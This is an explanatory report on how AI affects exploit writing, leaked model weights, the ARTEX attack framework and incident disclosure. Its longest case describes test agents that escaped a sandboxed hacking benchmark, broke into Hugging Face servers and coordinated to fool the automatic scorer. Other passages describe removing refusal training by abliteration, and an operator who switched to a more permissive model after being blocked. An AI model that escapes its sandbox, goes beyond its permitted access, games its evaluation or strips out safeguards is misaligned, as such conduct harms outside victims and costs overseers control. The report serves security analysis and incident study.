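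The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack might be better evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which AI systems produced working exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes. If many attackers could do that, the first attacks should come sooner after disclosure.

Attacks have come sooner after patches, but the biggest drop in the delay happened too early for language models to explain it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and then to 5 days in 2023. Fang and colleagues did not publish their GPT-4 experiment until April 2024.

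More recent figures are also hard to interpret. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that about 29 percent of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Attackers who began before the entry appeared can't have learned of the flaw from it. A shorter average time from publication to attack can therefore mean that attackers are using more zero-days rather than turning descriptions into exploits faster. The evidence for faster exploit writing would be stronger if attacks sped up mainly for flaws with detailed public entries and not for flaws with vague ones.

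Language models might also change which flaws attackers use. Judging by Allodi and Massacci's figures, few flaws have been worth a specialist's time. FORGE's success rate was about the same for flaws that EPSS rated likely to be attacked and for those it rated unlikely, although the simplified applications may have hidden real differences in difficulty. If an exploit costs a few dollars, attackers may start using previously ignored flaws in obscure software, and defenders could no longer safely fix those flaws last.

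Defenders can use the same systems. Sajadi and colleagues built AXE to help developers work out which reported flaws are real. FORGE uses its own attacks to write detection rules, and 93 percent of its rules for one widely used network monitor raised no false alarms on artificial harmless traffic. A company could run such a system on a new CVE entry to find out whether its software is at risk, but an attacker could start at the same time.

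### The Pentagon's weapons test reports

On 30 July 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its independent weapons testing office. The reports described how well major weapons worked and what was wrong with them. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers now need an official access card, which the department issues only after an FBI background check.

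The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of U.S. defence systems and critical infrastructure. It is concerned that many reports, each harmless enough to publish, could together reveal something that should be secret. The exploit experiments involved a different risk, because each agent worked on a single known flaw.

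The experiments provide little evidence about that risk. The closest is Chen and colleagues' finding that models wrote better exploits with information from more sources, but the improvement soon levelled off, and all the sources described the same flaw. The Pentagon does have one argument that software companies usually lack, which is that a weakness in an aircraft or a missile, like the one in master-key locks, can take years to fix.

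Critics questioned the reasoning and the motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding reports of malfunctioning weapons "could cost service members their lives". She and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that publication helps make sure the military fixes serious defects. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

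The department had already cut the testing office from 126 people to 30 and removed 90 programmes from its oversight. Earlier in 2026, other defence officials had blocked the public version of a yearly audit of the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years. A letter of 12 August released by Senator Warren's office (2026) cited a government audit that found the reorganisation had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense thought it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a proposed increase in military spending. The AI argument could still be sincere, but the restriction also fits a wider reduction in oversight unrelated to AI.

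The restriction also probably didn't keep the old reports from anyone. Foreign governments had already had up to 25 years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the reports were still on the same website on 17 August and that the department had only removed the links. POGO then published its own copies. Officials had also taken the reports offline briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but kept giving printed copies to news organisations.

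Restricting future reports could be more effective, because adversaries don't have copies of them. The department could instead leave out the details that would help an enemy most and publish the rest, so the public still learns which weapons don't work.

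## Leaked model weights and AI attack code

The Pentagon could unlink its reports but not recall the copies other people had made. A developer that loses control of its model weights has the same problem, and unlike a report, the weights are software an attacker can run.

Most people use a powerful AI model through its developer's website or programming interface. The weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can record requests, block some of them and close accounts. For example, Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned their accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

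### What someone with the weights can do

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer doesn't see the requests. They can also make as many attempts as their hardware allows, which helps with writing exploits because an agent may fail dozens of times before it succeeds.

A copy of a model's weights does not include the safeguards that the company runs around the model, such as separate programs that check requests and answers. Mistral, a French company, warned users about this when it published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral also trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In the company's own tests, the model refused 96.6 percent of them, which Mistral said was the highest rate for any open-weight model (one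 whose developer publishes the weights for download).

But anyone who has the weights can undo that training. They can train the model further on examples of compliance, or use a technique called abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Further training can also make a model better at a particular task.

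The copy is also permanent. The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that Mistral advertises this as a benefit, because no one can cut its customers off from a model they have downloaded. The same is true for criminals who download it. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, describes how outsiders apparently got into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Intruders of that kind, by contrast, can use a model only until the company shuts them out.

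Running a large model takes a lot of memory. If each of a trillion parameters takes half a byte, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 21 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. A criminal could rent a suitable server by the hour, but the rental company would have a customer record and might notice unusual activity. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop but are less capable.

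Training a model takes far more hardware than running one, and someone who steals the weights can skip the training. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. A company that short of chips would gain more from a finished set of weights than from almost any description of how a competitor had made them.

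To carry out an attack, someone with the weights still needs a goal, targets, and usually software that lets the model run commands and keeps track of its progress.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Three leaks of model weights are well documented. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. People were soon exchanging its image model over file-sharing networks, days after the company had launched it for paying subscribers. NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and hobbyists got the leaked model working in free software they already used for Stable Diffusion. They also blended its weights into many later anime models, so parts of it survived under other names.

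In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University described Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had trained to follow instructions for less than $600. Academics could have done this with the weights Meta was already giving them, but the leak let everyone else try it. In June two American senators wrote to Meta about the risk of fraud and malware. In July the company published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

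In the third leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He didn't demand its removal and suggested only that the uploader might credit Mistral. Hobbyists converted the file into a form they could retrain and made their own variants.

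Investigators have not publicly traced a serious cyberattack to any of these leaks, whereas new botnets appeared within days of Mirai's release. We can infer little from this about what would happen today, because none of the three models was much use for hacking. People could also soon download similar models legally. If a criminal had used LLaMA to write fraudulent emails, nothing in the emails would have shown it.

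### No documented leak of frontier weights

By the start of December 2026, no one had publicly documented a theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights, but an anonymous account had claimed one. Around 1 November it posted what it called an unfinished Anthropic model, as described in burner22, in *numbat*. The upload's file list included one of the model's 772 pieces, about 0.1 percent, and the account promised the rest would follow.

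The account offered weak evidence. It pointed out that the name "numbat" appeared in source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which had leaked in March 2026, but anyone who had read that code would also know the name. It also noted that the files' sizes and formats were consistent, which a competent forger could arrange. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month. Its loading instructions included an option that lets a download run its own code on the user's computer, which is a considerable risk with a file from an anonymous source.

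Even if the upload were genuine and complete, few people could use it. The account describes files totalling 7.72 terabytes, which would take about 85 of Amazon's specialised AI chips to hold in memory. A public leak of that size would at first help governments, companies and well-funded criminals. LLaMA reached hobbyists so quickly because its smallest version was less than a thousandth of the size.

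A breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, may have come closer to a theft of weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. A second intrusion on 24 October exposed tens of thousands of files. UNN doesn't identify the models, and a customer's partly built model is unlikely to be among the most capable.

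The known breaches at the leading developers have exposed conversations. OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a room where staff held sensitive discussions, and another in a bag elsewhere, according to Hayes in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*. The company said it had no sign that the employee it suspected had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, a summary of a Vox article.

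Lebanon24 also reports that the founders of a startup called Cathedral took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system where its staff discuss unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of the recent hacks but attributed it to testers who meant no harm. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such messages could reveal how a company trains its models. An ordinary criminal would have little use for that information, but it could save another AI company months of failed experiments.

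A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The resulting model has different weights, and it is uncertain how much of the original's ability it has. Transformer notes that no one outside Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, knows how much of Kimi's strength comes from distillation.

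No theft has been documented, but one could have happened. A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, just as Buckeye used the Equation Group's methods for months before outsiders noticed. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Mythos had sharply increased the incentive to steal from Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said of the industry, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments."

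### Evidence from weights that developers published

Because the known leaks are few and old, the best evidence about harm comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose. This evidence applies to leaks because the public is in much the same position whether a thief or the developer posts the weights.

The clearest harm is child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported in October 2023 that users of a single forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity found that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where no company could detect them. Offenders also trained models to depict particular real children. They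 had the main advantages of holding a model's weights, since they could run it unseen and without safeguards, and could train it further.

The problem has since spread to video. The foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Video models improved greatly over that period, and analysts may have become better at finding such material, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of open weights alone. The foundation also usually can't tell which model made a given file. Withdrawing a model from its official page would not stop people who already have a copy from using it.

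Most of the available figures on language models describe supply. The security company ThreatDown counted models on Hugging Face whose publishers had labelled them "abliterated", "uncensored" or something similar. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. The company found more than 6,000 in all, which were downloaded 22 million times in one 30-day period, an average of about 3,600 each.

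ThreatDown sells protection against the threats it describes, and its figures don't show what anyone did with the models. One person can download the same file many times, and publishers often post several compressed versions of a single model. Many users want uncensored models for fiction, sexual conversation or security work. Still, the count shows that removing safeguards has become routine, and criminals can download the modified models without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

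Some evidence suggests that criminals use such models. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint found criminals running language models without safeguards on private systems. Analysts can't easily measure activity on private systems, and Flashpoint, like ThreatDown, is a vendor.

People who download these models can become victims themselves. Linford (2026) reports in *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside* that a researcher scanned about 3.3 million collections of files on Hugging Face and found five models that hid malware, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five were advertised as uncensored, according to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. In two of them, the malware sent saved browser passwords to the attacker and mined cryptocurrency on idle computers.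 The attacker first uploaded these two without any means of starting the malware and added one in an update days later, so an early check of how the models behaved could have missed the malware.

Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security staff tried to use a leading commercial model to analyse the attack logs, but its safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive logs inside the company. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging governments not to ban open weights. Several signatories profit from open models, but Hugging Face's experience supports their argument that defenders need capable models too.

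### The Mythos drafts

In March 2026 Anthropic leaked written descriptions of its most powerful model, but not the model itself. The company's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and nearly 3,000 unpublished files had become searchable. Two security researchers found them, as Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model* explains. Fortune reviewed the files and told Anthropic, which then closed off access.

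The files included two drafts of a blog post that differed mainly in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". They also set out a plan to release it first to a small group of customers working on defence. Another file concerned a retreat for European chief executives at an English country house.

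The drafts described no software flaw and no way into Anthropic's servers, so an attacker who read them still had every step of an attack left to do. They did confirm that Anthropic had a model with unusual hacking ability, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense because it shows thieves where to look. That advantage was brief, since Anthropic published its own, much more detailed results for the model in April. If the same setting had exposed the weights, the company could have closed off access just as quickly, but anyone who had already copied them could have kept using Mythos.

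### ARTEX

People have also published attack software that needs an AI model to run. The best-documented example is ARTEX, which a Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 released on GitHub in late July 2026 for authorised security tests. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents searches for weaknesses, exploits them and collects data. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends requests to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

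Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. The FBI says criminals were using it by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it against South Korean banks. The developer removed the code a day later, too late to contain it. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a statement in which the developer announced that there would be no further public versions. The company Datadog counted more than 12,000 copies on GitHub, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), which is a weak source. Other people have since published translated and renamed versions.

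A month after the takedown, Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, which left roughly 815 that looked distinct. Check Point counted 1,608 live panels and 2,557 machines that had hosted one at some point, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Some probably belong to legitimate testers. Only about one in ten of the machines Censys found also ran another tool it classes as a threat. But a careful attacker would hide the panel from such scans.

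Ten of the panels were so badly configured that Check Point could read their databases, including the attackers' instructions. In one campaign, two ARTEX systems spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps, while their operator mostly asked about progress. They stole more than 300 certificates for signing apps, but only three suited the operator's purpose, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Using the AI models cost between $700 and $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate. In another campaign, the agents collected over 190,000 logins for a mobile game, of which perhaps 6,000 still worked.

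A third operator gave the agents 292 targets connected with payments and told them to steal cryptocurrency. When that failed, he let them find more victims themselves. In four days the agents exchanged about 400,000 messages, reported 230 security findings and stole nothing. They sometimes mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen money.

Attackers had to operate older packaged tools themselves and often choose the targets. ARTEX does much of both jobs, though not reliably. The FBI says some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Speed may make up for a low success rate, since an operator can target hundreds of organisations and continue with the attacks that work.

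Reports of ARTEX's successes often mix attempts with breaches. Several say an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise gave intruders access to more than 2,250 organisations. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these as attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that the security company Huntress had confirmed at least 162 compromises, about 7 percent of the attempts. iAfrica also reports that a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda had more than 200 targets and at least nine confirmed breaches, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

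The harm to people is clearer in other cases. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers took about 8.2 million records and used ARTEX in most of the attacks. In November, ARTEX was also the suspected tool in a breach of an unclassified American intelligence network, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), although officials had not said who was responsible.

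It is unclear how many of these attacks would have happened without ARTEX. Written testimony from June 2026, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes a suspected Chinese state-linked group that was already combining open-source tools with a framework of several AI agents. Censys found another published program of this kind, CyberStrikeAI, on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX. Removing ARTEX would therefore have left skilled groups with several other tools. The South Korean gang may have depended on ARTEX more, since it reportedly used the tool for most of its attacks.

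### Attack code compared with weights

ARTEX's users needed a capable model but didn't have to steal one. Chinese models were the most common on the ten exposed panels, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. The FBI found that these models showed no visible safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing. Three panels had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interrupt an attack only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model.

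Many of these attackers seem to have used hosted models, even though DeepSeek publishes its weights. Check Point could estimate the cost of the model use. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found a campaign in which attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then used them to fund the search for more keys. Using a hosted model is easier than running a large one, but the provider can block attackers. If all the major providers blocked them, open weights would become more important, because attackers could run the models on their own machines.

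Anthropic expects that the software around a model will come to distinguish dangerous attackers from others. It cites a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025, whose operators used fairly ordinary techniques but had an AI agent coordinate them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that access to a model is not the decisive factor. But ARTEX supports the argument, since the same models had been available to people who had not automated their attacks.

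This also changes the effect of a weight leak. Before July 2026, someone with a stolen model would have had to write or find software to direct it through an intrusion. Now the thief can download ARTEX and connect the model to it. A weight leak also reduces the remaining work for people who already have ARTEX.

### How far Mirai and EternalBlue are a guide

| Artifact | What it does | What the user must add | What limits the harm |
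|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai's source code | Takes over devices with factory passwords | Servers to control them | Better passwords and fewer weak devices |
| EternalBlue | Breaks into unpatched Windows machines | A payload, and code to make it spread | The patch |
| ARTEX | Directs AI models through an intrusion | A model and a goal | Fewer exposed flaws, and providers that block attackers |
| Weights of a capable model | Many kinds of work, including writing exploits | Hardware, a goal and software to direct the model | Patches for the flaws it finds, and better models for defenders |

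Mirai's code and EternalBlue each carried out one kind of attack, so defenders knew what to fix. Leaked model weights can be used for many kinds. A model that can write exploits reduces the work left in attacking both publicly catalogued flaws and those no one has discovered yet, and it can also write phishing emails or translate ransom notes. Defenders therefore have no single list of machines to check after a leak, although attackers don't get a finished tool from it either.

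A developer can improve the next version of a model, but can't make someone who has copied the old weights install it. Mirai's code is similar, and attackers still use it ten years after its release. EternalBlue couldn't be recalled either, but each updated computer was one fewer target. Defenders can reduce a stolen model's targets in a similar way only by fixing the flaws it finds, one at a time.

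Leaked weights lose some of their advantage as other models improve. The UK AI Security Institute put two open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A Hugging Face report puts the gap for open models in general at 2 to 5 months, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. However, Hugging Face hosts such models and has reason to present them favourably. Suppose a thief published the best closed model in January. On the institute's estimate, people could legally download an equally capable model between May and August. The leak would have made that ability available several months earlier, leaving defenders less time to find and fix flaws.

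That calculation could fail if governments stopped companies from publishing their strongest models, because a leaked model would keep its advantage for much longer. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works for OpenAI, has argued that the national security consequences of publishing frontier weights are becoming too severe, according to Transformer. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, separately defended Chinese open-source models and said a world dependent on a single model would be more vulnerable.

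The loss of relative value also matters only when attackers compete with defenders. Someone who uses an old model to look for flaws may find that the vendor has already used a newer one to help fix them. But someone who makes abuse images needs only a model that is good enough for that purpose, and better models elsewhere don't make the images less harmful.

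## What AI incident reports publish and leave out

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. Four organisations described it, each with a different mixture of prose, code and quoted text, so we can compare what attackers and defenders could get from each account.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym that asks an AI agent to write a working exploit for a known flaw. OpenAI switched off the models' safeguards and ran the test in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents could reach one shared service, JFrog's software package store Artifactory. From 8 July they exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online and used it to leave each other messages. Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed,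 uploaded malicious datasets that made the company's servers run their code, and collected more passwords and keys from those servers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

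### Four accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The disclosure explained the malicious dataset in a few sentences and advised users to replace their access tokens. On 27 July, the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline with examples of the commands the agents ran. An animated version, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), replays 17,613 recorded actions. It notes that the company removed or disguised live credentials, machine names and indicators of compromise, but showed the techniques as it had observed them.

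OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Its 38 pages consist of prose and a dated table of events, with no runnable code. On the same day, METR, which tests AI models, published a report of about 90 pages, written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), quotes the agents' messages and parts of their reasoning. JFrog published patches and short notices about the flaws in Artifactory.

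| Account | What an attacker could reuse | What was fixed before publication | What defenders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's timeline | The sequence of the attack, and fragments of code for weaknesses that other companies may share | The flaws in Hugging Face's own servers | Which warnings the company missed, and which settings let the agents spread |
| OpenAI's report | Explanations of several flaws in Artifactory | Artifactory, for customers who had updated | How agents got out of a closed test environment |
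| METR's report | Ways of organising many agents | OpenAI had shut down the research model | Why agents joined the attack |
| JFrog's notices and patches | The location of the flaws, for a reader who compares the old program with the new | The same flaws, for customers who install the update | Which versions to replace |

### Old code and current software

The code in Hugging Face's timeline was of little use against Hugging Face itself, though it looks like the most dangerous material in the four accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced several fragments. In the one that made a server run the agents' code, a placeholder replaces their program, but an attacker could write a substitute without much trouble. Hugging Face was better protected by having closed the flaw at least 11 days earlier. It runs the affected servers itself, so no customers had to install an update.

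Other companies that process strangers' datasets may have similar flaws, and the timeline shows attackers what to try. The later stages of the attack would also work elsewhere, because they relied more on badly protected credentials than on flaws in code. But these methods were not new. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* (2026) divides the attack into seven steps and says none would have surprised a reader of penetration-test reports in 2015. Skilled attackers therefore learned little from the timeline, but beginners got a worked example, which Willison called a "crash-course" in modern security.

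OpenAI's report may have been more useful to attackers, even without code, because it describes flaws in software that other companies run. It explains, in a few sentences each, how the agents obtained an administrator's token from Artifactory, made Artifactory store a false file under a trusted name, and ran their own program on it. The first step exploited a logic flaw, and people can often work out how to exploit such flaws from a written description, as they did with React2Shell. A reader with an old copy of Artifactory could test each attempt in private.

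JFrog's own descriptions are much less detailed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), a Spanish copy of one public catalogue entry, has one sentence on a weakness in how Artifactory handles authentication, which may let an attacker gain extra access "under specific conditions". It lists the affected versions but not the conditions. On the scale from a bare notice to a packaged tool, this entry comes close to describing a cause in general terms, while OpenAI's report names the component and what went wrong in it.

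### Tools that the agents published themselves

Some of what Hugging Face removed from its timeline had already been public. The agents stored tools and stolen data in public repositories on the site, where anyone could have downloaded them. A security company's monitoring picked up two of these repositories, and the company retrieved 510 of their 544 files, according to its article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public* (2026). The retrieved files included the source code of dozens of tools, four systems for controlling hijacked machines, and stolen files that were mostly intact.

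The uploads in those two repositories cover about eight and a half hours of a 108-hour intrusion, so the agents probably left more elsewhere. The security company collected its copy automatically. Criminals who watch public uploads could have done the same, though no one has shown that they did.

OpenAI did record one reuse of leftover tools, by its own agents. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key and code for forging tokens in Artifactory's storage, both left there by the earlier agents. They used the key and code to make themselves administrators again without having to start over. On the same day, agents noticed that their machine had a publicly known Linux flaw. They downloaded a public exploit for it, which saved them from writing their own, and adapted it to take control of the machine.

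### Private reports, patches and publication

The companies mostly released details after fixes were available.

| Date in 2026 | Private reports and fixes | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a first Artifactory flaw to JFrog | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face has closed its flaws and replaced the affected credentials | Hugging Face's first disclosure |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | |
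| 21 July | | OpenAI's first public statement |
| 27 July | Fixed versions of Artifactory are available | Hugging Face's timeline, and catalogue entries for several Artifactory flaws |
| 12 August | | Catalogue entry for the flaw that let agents store false files |
| 26 August | | OpenAI's and METR's reports |

OpenAI published its detailed descriptions 51 days after its first private report and 30 days after the first catalogue entries. The professionals Ablon and Bogart studied typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a finished exploit, so a competent group that started from JFrog's patches could have had one before OpenAI's descriptions appeared. The descriptions mattered more to people who could not build an exploit from a patch alone.

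Customers who run their own copy of Artifactory had to install the update themselves, and JFrog gave them limited help in judging how urgent it was. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* criticized JFrog for not saying what initial access an attacker needed, how many flaws the agents had used, or which version OpenAI had been running. JFrog and OpenAI also had not confirmed whether the flaws in the July catalogue entries were the ones the agents exploited. Those answers could have helped customers decide whether to update that night or at the weekend, but they could also have helped attackers choose which flaw to study.

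The private report of 6 July did not stop the intrusion. By then OpenAI had blocked the first flaw in its own copy of Artifactory, and it resumed the tests on 7 July. Minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, using what OpenAI says was a different, previously unknown flaw. Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready protects against attackers who would learn of it from the announcement, but not against an attacker that finds flaws itself.

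### What defenders learned

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs but not published them. Such traces later identified the attacker. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data, and neither company yet realised that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

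If Hugging Face had published those two traces on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised itself in them four days earlier, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Hugging Face may not have found the traces by then. Publishing them would also have implicated a company that could have been another victim, and would have shown a criminal attacker which traces to remove. Hugging Face could have avoided both problems by asking the server's owner privately.

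The indicators were probably less useful than usual to other organizations. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents sent their commands through legitimate public services, using more than a hundred addresses and discarding each after one use. Another company would have gained nothing by blocking those addresses, and it could not have blocked the services without disrupting ordinary work.

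A description of the agents' behaviour stays useful for longer. The security company Elastic (2026) matched its existing detection rules to the stages in Hugging Face's timeline, so its customers could check which stages they would have noticed. noze also relays several of Hugging Face's admissions. Its security systems had raised warnings during the attack, but nothing combined them into an alarm. A configuration error had given one shared account administrator rights on several groups of servers. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. Another victim of the same agents could search its own logs again using the description of the encoding.

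JFrog warned that agents can use even a forgotten upload credential as a shared memory, and told customers to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach.

METR's report was most useful to AI developers because it changed the explanation of why the attack happened. Hugging Face could only infer the agents' purpose from what they did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and thought Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI also described an attempt to find the answers. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the shared message board. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

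Many of these agents had unsolvable tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Developers can use this finding, which they could not have learned from a list of addresses or the exploit code, to remove broken tasks from their tests.

An attacker could learn from METR's report how to organise agents, which makes the report a template hazard in Bostrom's sense. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents worked out this arrangement without instructions, so attackers with equally capable models may not need the example, and attackers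 with weaker models may not be able to use it.

### Looking for copied attacks

Reports of later attacks on Artifactory do not link any of them to the published accounts. In the closest case, JFrog patched another serious flaw in Artifactory on 28 August, two days after OpenAI's report. According to The Stack, the flaw let someone without a login create an administrator's token. Decoy machines run by the security company watchTowr recorded attackers exploiting it from 1 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) also passed on reports of attacks.

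No one, including JFrog, has said publicly who found this flaw, and OpenAI's report does not mention it. Because JFrog needed time to write the patch, the finder probably knew of the flaw before OpenAI published. The Hugging Face incident may have led more people to examine Artifactory, which would be an attention hazard. The attackers could have worked from the patch or a public proof of concept without reading anything about OpenAI's agents.

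Another entry in the records could easily be mistaken for a copied attack. According to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the false-file flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, the day after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI's agents had exploited the flaw themselves. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* connects the listing with OpenAI's account and names no other attacker. The Stack said the agents used this flaw to escape, but OpenAI says they used it in a separate attempt against its own systems, which did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

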